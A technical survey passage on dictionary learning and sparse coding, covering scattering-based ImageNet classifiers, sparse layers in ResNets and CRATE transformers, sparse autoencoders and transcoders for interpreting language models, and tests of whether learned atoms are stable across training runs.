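A dictionary suits denoising because the output is an image, but most of the detail in an image is irrelevant to its class label. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) measured how much a single dictionary could contribute to classification on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

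Their system has three parts. The first is a scattering transform, a network whose filters are fixed wavelets. It filters the image, discards signs or phases, averages over regions about 16 pixels wide, and filters again to recover some of the detail lost in averaging. Small shifts and deformations of the image therefore have only a mild and regular effect on the output. The second part uses a learned linear map to reduce each position in the image to 256 numbers, then codes them with nonnegative weights on 2,048 learned atoms. The third part is an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 4,096 units that predicts the class from the codes.

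The coding step consists of 12 layers of the form

z ← ReLU(z + Wᵀ(x − Dz) − λₙ)

where x is now the list of 256 numbers and the threshold λₙ falls from layer to layer. With W = D, this is a fast relative of ISTA. With W free, it resembles LISTA. Zarka and colleagues trained both versions for classification and compared them with other inputs to the same type of classifier. Top-1 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy if any of the first five is.

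| Representation | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (hand-designed image statistics) | 55.6 | 78.4 |
| AlexNet (a deep network from 2012) | 56.5 | 79.1 |
| Scattering plus three learned layers | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Scattering alone | 42.0 | 65.3 |
| Scattering plus sparse code z, W = D | 59.2 | 81.0 |
| Scattering plus reconstruction Dz, W = D | 56.9 | 79.3 |
| Scattering plus sparse code z, W free | 62.8 | 83.7 |

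Adding the dictionary raised top-1 accuracy by 17.2 percentage points over scattering alone, enough to beat AlexNet. The codes were sparse, with about 4% of the weights nonzero, or roughly 80 atoms at each position. The part of the input they left out had about half the norm of the input. Even so, the reconstruction Dz gave far better accuracy than the full scattering output, so most of what the dictionary discarded was probably irrelevant to the class.

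Freeing W added another 3.6 points of accuracy but also about 500,000 parameters, so some of the gain may come from the added parameters rather than from breaking the link with the dictionary. With W = D, Zarka and colleagues found that the 12 layers came within a relative squared error of 0.02 of the true ℓ1 code, compared with 0.45 for 12 steps of ISTA. Their convergence theorem did not cover this case, because it requires the number of active atoms times the coherence to be below ½, and the actual value was about 60. With W free, the output did not minimize the ℓ1 objective. The extra accuracy therefore came from a code that no longer had its mathematical definition, so Zarka and colleagues kept W = D in the rest of their analysis.

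AlexNet was already an old benchmark in 2019, and ResNet-152, a much deeper network, had a top-5 accuracy of 94.1%, about 13 points above the system with W = D. The classifier on top of the codes is not transparent. When Zarka and colleagues replaced it with a linear one, which keeps each atom's contribution to the score separate, top-1 accuracy fell from 59.2% to 51.6%.

### What one layer of atoms cannot express

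A single dictionary followed by a linear score has three limitations that additional layers can remove.

First, a linear score over atoms cannot represent some combinations of them. Suppose an image belongs to a class if it contains exactly one of two atoms, and the score w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b must be positive only for images in the class, where z₁ and z₂ are 1 if the atom is present and 0 if it is absent. Each atom alone must give a positive score, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Having both atoms or neither must not, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy both. A dictionary can add a third atom for the combination, but ten properties that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations. A second layer can instead reuse the first layer's atoms to represent combinations.

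Invariance is also a problem. A code that reconstructs its input accurately has to record where everything is, so it must change when an edge moves by two pixels, even though a classifier should usually ignore the move. In Zarka and colleagues' system, the scattering transform provides tolerance to such shifts before the dictionary is applied, and they credit it with making one dictionary enough.

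Finally, each patch is coded without using the pixels around it. In the K-SVD denoiser, each pixel's final value depends only on the 15 by 15 pixels covered by the patches that contain it. A faint line may be impossible to tell from noise within that area but obvious in a wider view. A second round extends the area to 29 by 29 pixels and a third to 43 by 43, which may partly explain why repeated rounds helped Deep K-SVD. NLRNet, the best denoiser in the table, uses information from even farther away.

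These limitations matter less for denoising than for classification. Janjušević and colleagues doubt that removing noise requires any understanding of what an image shows, and their network matched DnCNN without the internal feature channels that deep networks use to build such understanding. If they are right, this would help explain why explicit atoms lose a fraction of a decibel in denoising but many percentage points in classification.

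### Sparse coding inside deep vision networks

Each layer of a deep network can have its own dictionary. In *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) replaced convolutional layers in ResNets with layers that compute a sparse code of their input, using two steps of an accelerated form of ISTA, and left the rest of the network unchanged. On ImageNet, replacing only the first layer changed top-1 accuracy from 68.98% to 69.47% in the 18-layer network and from 72.83% to 72.67% in the 34-layer network. Replacing every convolutional layer gave 69.37% and 72.54%, respectively. Differences this small could easily arise by chance between training runs. But replacing only the first layer made the 18-layer network use 56% more memory and train 14% more slowly.

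The network loses almost no accuracy here because it keeps its depth and is still trained for the task. However, less of it is readable, since the first layer's atoms are small colour pictures but an atom in the tenth layer is a pattern over the ninth layer's outputs. Two solver steps also give only a rough approximation of the sparse code.

The new layers did make the network easier to adjust. Raising λ after training makes a sparse coding layer ignore more of its input, which helps when the input is noisy. On small photographs with added Gaussian noise, the standard 18-layer ResNet classified 44.4% correctly and the version with a sparse first layer classified 50.6% correctly. Choosing λ to suit the noise raised the sparse version's accuracy to 64.9%, although this requires knowing the type of noise in advance. Dai and colleagues also report that changing λ raised accuracy from 0.1% to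 35.2% on images altered to fool the network. That is weaker evidence, because they designed the alterations for the original λ, and an attacker who knew about the change could design new ones.

Transformers are a harder test. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. In every layer, attention exchanges information between tokens, and then a small two-matrix network, the MLP, processes each token separately. CRATE, a transformer whose layers all derive from one mathematical objective, replaces the MLP with a single step of ISTA, a sparse coding algorithm. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) reports that CRATE's ImageNet accuracy is similar to that of a ViT with the same number of parameters, about 22 million. The longer *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction: Compression Is All There Is?* (2023) reports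 that removing the ISTA step reduced accuracy from 70.8% to 61.9%.

The gap widened at larger sizes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, set CRATE's 70.8% against 84.0% for the standard ViT-B/16. This comparison exaggerates the cost of the atoms, since the ViT is larger and had also trained on a bigger dataset. But making CRATE larger raised its accuracy by only 0.5 points. Yang and colleagues suspected the dictionary, which had no more atoms than the tokens had dimensions, and made three changes:

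- **Four times as many atoms** added 5.3 points.
- **A separate dictionary for the output**, different from the one that finds the code, added 2.0 points.
- **A shortcut that adds the block's input to its output** added 0.7 points.

Two-thirds of the improvement thus came from enlarging the dictionary while keeping the link between code and reconstruction. Breaking the link helped less, as it had for Zarka and colleagues, and again added parameters. The resulting model, CRATE-α, reached 81.2% with the same patch size as ViT-B/16, and 85.1% in its best version. It was further behind on text, where its prediction loss with 120 million parameters was 3.14, compared with 2.85 for a GPT-2 model of similar size, though Yang and colleagues had completed only 55% of the planned training.

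Yang and colleagues also report that CRATE-α is more interpretable than a ViT, but they measured how well its internal features outline objects in photographs, not whether people can tell what an atom stands for. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) adds that a CRATE-α block passes on a cleaned-up version of its input instead of the sparse code. Anyone who wants to read the code has to look inside the block.

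### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Most of these scores are outdated. AlexNet dates from 2012 and DnCNN from 2017, and Elad and colleagues rank transformer-based denoisers above DnCNN in their survey. The older experiments are still useful because they change one part of a system at a time, but they don't show how large the gap is today.

The more recent *ViT-5* (2026), an improved but otherwise ordinary vision transformer, reaches 86.0% on ImageNet after training on ImageNet alone. CRATE-α's best score is only 0.9 points lower, but CRATE-α was first trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K, so the gap with equal data is probably wider. Work on transformers derived from explicit objectives continues, though not always with a dictionary block. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) describes one that consists entirely of attention steps.

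A different approach leaves the inner layers alone and makes only the final features sparse. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) applies it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A large CLIP model trained with sparse features from the start classified images 0.5% better than its ordinary counterpart, on average across six benchmarks, without any training on their categories. It was consistently worse at retrieval, which means finding the image that fits a caption or the caption that fits an image. The sparse features may be easier to read one by one, but a deep network still computes them. For comparison, *Sparse CLIP* includes a sparse autoencoder fitted to an already trained CLIP model. Replacing the model's features with the autoencoder's reconstruction lowered performance by 1% to 2%, because the reconstruction was imperfect.

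## Fitting a dictionary to the activations of a trained network

A sparse autoencoder fitted to a trained network lowers the network's accuracy only if researchers feed its reconstructions back into the network. They can instead leave the network unchanged and use the atoms only to describe its activations, though this description may be incomplete or wrong.

Most of this work concerns transformer language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A vector for each token, called the residual stream, carries information from layer to layer, and the attention step and MLP in each layer add their outputs to it. The data points x are usually these vectors or the activations of the MLP's units, recorded over a large body of text.

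### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes a code z and a reconstruction x̂ as follows:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix W has one row for each atom, and b and c are learned offsets. Papers on SAEs usually call the atoms features or latents. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, kept the atoms at unit length and minimized the average of

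‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

This is the usual ℓ1 objective, but the encoder has to find each code with one matrix multiplication and one ReLU. The encoder is equivalent to a single LISTA layer that starts from z = 0 and allows only nonnegative codes.

The rows of W do not have to equal the atoms, which helps when atoms are similar. Take d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine similarity is 0.8. If the encoder used the atoms as its rows, the input d₁ would give outputs of 1 and 0.8. With the rows (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3), d₁ gives (1, 0) and d₂ gives (0, 1), but these rows are longer than the atoms, so they amplify noise by up to two-thirds. Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern in their trained encoders, where three atoms for different kinds of base64 text had similar directions but their encoder rows were further apart. Base64 is a way of writing binary data as letters and digits.

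Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the ℓ1 penalty with a fixed limit. Their encoder keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W(x − b))

Training then minimizes only the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², so no penalty shrinks the weights of the active atoms. The designer sets the number of active atoms, k, directly. At the same sparsity, this version had a lower error than the ReLU version, and the advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. One drawback is that every token gets k atoms, whether it is a comma or a technical term.

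### Training

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a transformer with a single layer, in these steps:

1. Run the transformer on 40 million passages, record the MLP activations at 250 tokens in each, and shuffle the resulting 10 billion vectors.
2. Take 8,192 vectors, compute their codes and reconstructions, and adjust D, W and the offsets slightly to lower the objective, keeping the atoms at unit length.
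3. Repeat this a million times without reusing any vector, which takes about 8 billion of them.
4. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, restart every atom that has not been active in the last 12,500 steps.

They restarted an atom by setting it to a badly reconstructed activation vector, scaled to unit length. K-SVD replaces unused atoms in much the same way. They also gave the atom a short encoder row so that it would respond only weakly at first and not disrupt the others.

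Dead atoms, which have stopped responding to any input, are a serious problem in large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of atoms died without countermeasures. They started W as the transpose of D and added a second error term that trains dead atoms to reconstruct whatever the active ones leave out. With these changes, only 7% of the atoms were dead at the end of training in a 16-million-atom dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4.

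### The first large dictionaries

The MLP that Bricken and colleagues studied had 512 units, and their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 atoms. The dictionary they examined most closely had 4,096 atoms, one of which responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this atom is active. The share is 98% where the atom is strongly active and 25% where it is barely active. No single unit of the network behaves like this, and the unit whose activity correlates best with the atom responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

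Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. They fitted dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms to the residual stream halfway through the model. They found atoms for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and errors in code. Many atoms responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images of it, although the dictionaries had been trained only on text. Fewer than 300 atoms were active on an average token. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the atoms were dead, leaving about 12 million live ones.

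These results showed that the method finds recognisable atoms in a large model. They are weaker evidence about the typical atom, because Templeton and colleagues chose their detailed examples for their straightforward interpretations.

### Labelling an atom

An atom learned from pixels is a picture, but the Arabic-script atom is a list of 512 numbers, one for each unit in the MLP. Twenty-seven of them have an absolute value of at least 0.1, and the three largest by that measure are negative. Nothing in this list suggests Arabic, so the atom needs a label based on the inputs that activate it.

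The encoder W determines which inputs activate an atom, so the same dictionary could have different labels with a different encoder. An atom's effect on the output is further evidence for its label. Multiplying the atom by the network's output weights shows which next tokens it makes more likely, and for this atom they are mostly pieces of Arabic characters. This is a good approximation in a one-layer model, but in a deep model the later layers can change the effect.

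Nobody can label millions of atoms by hand, so researchers use language models:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and record where the atom is active.
2. Show a language model some of these passages, with the activations marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give only the description and some new passages to a fresh copy of the language model, and ask it to predict the atom's activations.
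4. Score the label by how well the predictions match the recorded values.

The score depends heavily on the passages in step 3. Gao and colleagues describe an atom that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" but is labeled "stop". Suppose the atom is active on 100 tokens in a text where "stop" occurs 2,000 times. The label predicts all 100 activations, so its recall is 100%, but its precision is only 5%. If the test mixes activating passages with random ones, the label still gets a nearly perfect score, because almost none of the random passages contain "stop". Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their atoms become more specific.

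Of the 60 test passages Bricken and colleagues used, 20 were near misses that contained the atom's strongest tokens in other contexts. They also sampled passages across the whole range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic unit can look consistent to someone who sees only its strongest examples. For a human check, one of the researchers scored atoms and network units without knowing which was which, on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median score was 12 for the atoms and 0 for the units. Templeton and colleagues asked a language model to rate, from 0 to 3, how well passages that activate an atom match its label. This doesn't test whether the atom is active whenever the concept is present.

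A good score does not show that an atom reflects something the network learned. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and fitted a new dictionary. The median automated score was higher than for the trained transformer. Many of the new atoms responded to a single token, such as "file", so a label could predict their activity almost perfectly. The atoms' effects on the output did distinguish the two networks. When a language model used an atom's label to judge whether the atom would make particular tokens more likely, it averaged 74% accuracy for the trained transformer and about 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one.

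### One-pass encoders and the best code

Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary learning methods but settled on SAEs for two reasons. First, an SAE can easily train on billions of data points. Second, they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong", meaning that these methods could recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot access. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, so the network is certainly not doing that. An SAE's encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so anything the encoder can extract should also be accessible to the network.

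An SAE's codes are less accurate than those found by solving a separate sparse inference problem for each data point. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as amortized sparse inference because it learns one function for all data points. The amortization gap is the difference between the codes this function produces and the best ones. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder made of one linear map and one nonlinearity cannot close this gap if codes may use two or more atoms, even when the data allow exact recovery.

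We can show why for nonnegative codes and a ReLU encoder. Set the offset b to zero, and let w be the encoder row for atom d₁ and c its offset. For the input td₁, the output must be t for every positive t, so w·d₁ = 1 and c = 0. If another atom dⱼ is added with strength s, the output must still be t for every positive s, so w·dⱼ = 0. This means w must be at right angles to every other atom, which was possible with two atoms in two dimensions. But in an overcomplete dictionary, the other atoms usually span the whole space, so only w = 0 is at right angles to all of them, which contradicts w·d₁ = 1.

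The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap. O'Neill and colleagues measured it on synthetic data with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, an iterative solver's codes correlated with the true ones over 10% better than the SAE's. They then compared three encoders, each with 16,896 atoms, on activations from GPT-2, an early language model. The three were a standard SAE, an encoder with an extra hidden layer, and an iterative solver that took 100 steps per code. GPT-4o wrote and tested labels for 500 atoms from each. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

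| Encoder | Error (share of variance) | Active atoms per token | Dead atoms | Median F1 of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Extra hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative solver | 0.070 | 19 | none | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer had a lower error than the standard SAE and used fewer atoms per token, and its atoms were much easier to label. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not require a simple encoder. They also argue that a one-step encoder is too restrictive, because a transformer builds its activations through many rounds of attention and MLPs. But they do not know why the extra layer made the atoms so much easier to label, and they had not optimized the solver for an experiment of this size.

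These label scores do not show whether stronger encoders find features that the network doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues worried about whether the network could access a feature, but the scores measure how predictable an atom's activity is, and atoms from the shuffled transformer were predictable too. Testing whether the network uses a feature requires changing the atom's strength inside the network and observing the effect on later layers.

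### K-SVD at the scale of a language model

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, addressed the problem of scale. Their algorithm alternates between coding and updating atoms, as K-SVD does, with four main changes:

- **Coding** uses matching pursuit with precomputed dot products, both between atoms and between atoms and data. Each further pick then needs only a search for the largest value and a vector addition.
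- **Atom updates** run in parallel groups, with one atom per processor thread, and the threads share their results after each group. This is a compromise between K-SVD's one-at-a-time updates and a fully parallel update.
- **The singular value decomposition** computes only the first singular vector, using a matrix whose size does not depend on the number of data points.
- **Each iteration** uses a batch of 65,536 data points instead of the full dataset.

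They fitted a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, with 20 active per code, to 2.6 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Each vector has 2,304 dimensions. The fit took about 8 minutes. They estimated from timings on a smaller problem that the original K-SVD would have taken over 30 days.

Valentin and colleagues then compared the DB-KSVD dictionaries with SAEs on SAEBench, whose tests include how well a dictionary preserves the model's predictions and how easily a language model can label its atoms. DB-KSVD beat the standard ReLU SAE on almost every measure and was competitive with newer SAEs, but it did worse on labelling. They suspect that high coherence was the cause, since the dictionary contained many pairs of almost identical atoms. A variant that learns a small group of atoms first and fits later groups to the remaining error had lower coherence and better label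 scores, but it preserved the model's predictions slightly less well. On activations from a vision model, DB-KSVD had slightly better label scores than the SAE (0.802 against 0.797) and a better reconstruction, but its single atoms were worse at detecting known concepts.

Valentin and colleagues suggest that the two algorithms may score alike, despite their differences, because both are near the theoretical limit. The similar scores could also come from their shared goal of minimizing squared error with a limited number of atoms. Still, the result shows that the SAE's one-pass encoder is not a large handicap on these tests. It only partly addresses the objection about scale, because the largest dictionary had 16,384 atoms, about a two-thousandth as many as Templeton and colleagues used.

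In the theory that Valentin and colleagues draw on, the minimum number of data points needed to identify a dictionary rises with the square of the number of atoms, so four times as many atoms need at least 16 times as much data. This is a lower bound, whereas Gribonval and colleagues derived a sufficient amount of data, which grows cubically. The number of active atoms per code covered by coherence-based guarantees rises only with the square root of the activations' dimension, so doubling that number requires four times as many dimensions. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the same work states both relationships the wrong way round, with squares in place of square roots.

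### Reconstruction error and the model's loss

The simplest measure of what a dictionary misses is the squared reconstruction error as a share of the activations' variance. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Length scales with the square root of variance, so the typical error could be up to 59% as large as an activation's typical distance from the mean.

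A larger dictionary reduces this error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fit their GPT-4 results much better when they assumed that some error remains however large the dictionary is. In their fit, this remaining error is about 18% of the variance with 128 active atoms per token. It might be noise, or structure that a sum of a few atoms cannot express.

Squared error weights errors equally in every direction, but the network may depend heavily on a direction in which its activations vary little. A second test therefore replaces the activations with their reconstructions, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises.

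Researchers often compare this rise with the rise caused by setting the activations to zero. By this measure, the 4,096-atom dictionary of Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution, and their largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. They warn that zeroing the MLP may be an especially bad baseline. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP.

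The baseline is even more lenient for the residual stream, because zeroing it wipes out nearly everything the network has computed so far. Suppose the normal loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12. A dictionary that recovers 98.2% of that increase still adds 0.18 to the loss, so the typical probability given to the correct token falls by about 16%. The 16-million-atom dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2%. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much computing power it would take to train a language model to the same loss. For GPT-4 running on the reconstructions, this was 10% of what GPT-4 itself had needed, which shows how much the dictionary misses far more clearly than the 98.2% score does.

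### Replacing the network's computation

An SAE describes activations at one point in a network and leaves open how the network computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders, which approximate the computation itself. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output through a wide layer in which few units are active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this across layers. Each atom reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

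ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ z₁ + D₂→ₗ z₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ zₗ

Here ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output at layer l, zᵢ is the code at layer i, and Dᵢ→ₗ contains the vectors that the atoms of layer i add at layer l. Substituting these predictions for every MLP gives a replacement model that runs on its own but keeps the original attention steps.

The largest version for an 18-layer language model had 10 million atoms and gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes easy cases. Errors also build up from layer to layer. If each of the 17 layers with an MLP independently preserved the prediction 96% of the time, all 17 would preserve it only about half the time.

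To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model by adding each layer's reconstruction error back as a constant and holding the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values. The output then matches the original exactly, but it would match even if the atoms were random, so the match is not evidence for the atoms. The errors appear in the resulting diagrams as nodes with no inputs, so an explanation traced back to an error stops there. Because attention is held fixed, the diagrams also don't explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

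The corrected model may still compute the output differently from the original network. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed atoms' strengths in the original network and found that the effects generally matched their diagrams, with some deviations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates a mismatch in a small logical network whose true computation is known. The transcoder produced the right output but misrepresented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, an error that the usual sparsity penalties encouraged.

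### Transparency with a remainder

With the reconstruction error written as r, an activation is

x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + r

The remainder r is as hard to interpret as the original activation, but if the next step is a linear score w·x, its contribution w·r can be calculated. Suppose the score is 2.0, with 1.5 from the labelled atoms and the offset and 0.5 from r. If the network acts on any score above 1.8, the labelled atoms and the offset are not enough to explain the action. Anyone who claims that a single decision is transparent should therefore report the size of w·r, because the average error over many inputs may be much smaller or larger. When later layers are nonlinear, the equivalent check is to remove r and see whether the decision changes.

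The remainder also limits what someone can conclude when no atom for a property is active. If a property occurs on one token in 100,000 and the dictionary misses everything in the activation on those tokens, its average error rises by only about 0.001% of the variance, too little for training or the usual measurements to reveal the omission. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their set of atoms is incomplete. If no active atom has a label related to deception, for example, the model may still represent deception in the remainder or through a mislabeled atom.

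## Testing whether extracted atoms are stable and divide concepts correctly

Training a dictionary twice on the same activations, from different random initializations, produces two different dictionaries. Atoms that appear in only one may reflect the dictionary's training more than the network. Even when an atom appears in both, it can divide concepts in unexpected ways, such as an atom for dogs that stays inactive on labradors.

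### Refitting with another random seed

Atoms have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing their atoms. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They counted an atom as shared if matching by its vector and matching by its encoder row gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 atoms for an MLP in Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their atoms, and dictionaries of about 131,000 atoms for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

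Even with nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of the atoms in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these atoms were still easy to label. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The atom matched to it in another dictionary responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. A good label therefore does not show that another training run would find the same atom. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a network uses.

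Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied in *Position* that well-trained dictionaries can be consistent. They measured consistency as the average absolute cosine similarity between paired atoms. TopK dictionaries with 16,384 atoms reached 0.80 on Pythia-160M, while two equally large sets of random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.15 at most.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. If half of the atoms matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the 0.7 threshold. Song and colleagues also used the score they reported to choose each method's settings, so 0.80 is close to a best case. Their dictionaries were half the size of those in the other Pythia experiment, where Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow.

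The disagreement about training methods is harder to explain. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with an ℓ1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. The first comparison used GPT-2 and the second Pythia, with different training settings, so neither result shows which method generally produces more stable dictionaries.

Frequent atoms are generally more stable. In the TopK dictionaries of Song and colleagues, atoms active on fewer than about 2 in a million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent atoms. Partners with more similar vectors also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of the two labels at 8.3 out of 10 on average for the 83% of pairs with cosine similarity above 0.58, and at 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58.

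Training on too little data also makes atoms less reproducible, and the reconstruction error may not show this. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to the reference, but only 29% of the atoms strictly matched it, up from 2% with 5 million. Lack of data probably doesn't explain the 42% on Pythia, though, because Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues proved that separately trained dictionaries agree as the amount of data grows without limit, but only by assuming that the objective has a single best set of atoms and that training finds it.

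### Stable atoms with unstable codes

People who use a dictionary to interpret a particular input rely on that input's code, but two fits with the same atoms can give it different codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen throughout a dataset. Suppose four atoms lie in one plane, no two are parallel, and weights may be negative. The first two can reproduce every point in the plane, and so can the other two. Two encoders could then share the same dictionary and have the same error but use different atoms for every such point.

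Their approximate isometry condition excludes such cases. It applies only to combinations of atoms that the observed codes use. Suppose two sparse autoencoders meet this condition and reconstruct almost every input with small error. If atoms also occur in varied combinations with varied weights, the theorem guarantees that the two have nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The guarantee covers only the kind of data used in training, whereas the classical uniqueness theorems cover every sufficiently sparse code. When Nelson and colleagues formalized the proof for a computer, they found that their assumption about varied weights was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

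They then tested three changes to a standard TopK autoencoder, adding them one at a time:

- **Signed weights.** The encoder keeps the 40 outputs with the largest absolute values, so a single atom can represent a direction and its opposite.
- **An isometry penalty.** Training also minimizes their estimate of how far the atoms are from meeting the condition.
- **A five-step encoder.** The encoder refines each code repeatedly, as in LISTA.

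They used the synthetic data with random and clustered atoms, and activations from Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. In the table, atom similarity is the average cosine similarity between paired atoms. Code overlap is again the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The last column gives the overlap when OMP computes the codes from the same dictionaries. A lower isometry score is better.

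| Data | Version | Error | Isometry score | Atom similarity | Code overlap | Overlap with OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random atoms | Standard | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| | Signed | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| | + penalty | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| | + five steps | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Clustered atoms | Standard | 0.357 | 0.120 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 |
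| | Signed | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
| | + penalty | 0.319 | 0.095 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| | + five steps | 0.040 | 0.230 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 |
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| | Signed | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| | + penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| | + five steps | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
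| DINOv2 | Standard | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| | Signed | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| | + penalty | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| | + five steps | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

On Pythia-160M, the standard version had an atom similarity of 0.81 but a code overlap of only 0.40. With 40 active atoms per code, this means that two runs agreed on about 23 of them for a typical token. Part of the disagreement comes from atoms that have no good match in the other run, so code overlap does not measure the encoders alone. But signed weights raised atom similarity by only 0.06 while raising code overlap by 0.23, so the two scores do not simply move together.

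The isometry penalty increased the overlap of the OMP codes on both networks, which suggests that it made the dictionaries easier to use consistently. It made the autoencoder's own codes more consistent on DINOv2 but less consistent on Pythia. The five-step encoder nearly solved the synthetic problem, but on both networks its atoms and codes were the least consistent, even though its error was the lowest. Nelson and colleagues suspect the remaining obstacle is optimization, meaning that training stops at different solutions in different runs.

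Standard benchmarks would not have revealed these differences. All four versions had an accuracy between 0.906 and 0.909 on a test for known concepts in the Pythia codes.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, had more success with iterative coding on real activations. They removed the learned encoder and solved an ℓ1 problem for every input. They then recomputed the selected atoms' weights without the ℓ1 penalty, which shrinks them. They also penalized active atoms for being too similar to each other. Across two vision models and two language models, the similarity between paired atoms averaged 0.84, only 1.9% better than the best of six alternatives. The correlation between paired atoms' weights averaged 0.78, 13.3% better than the best alternative.

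The outcomes may differ because the solver has no parameters of its own, so its codes follow from the dictionary. Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder learns separate matrices that can differ between runs. The solver makes training slower, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

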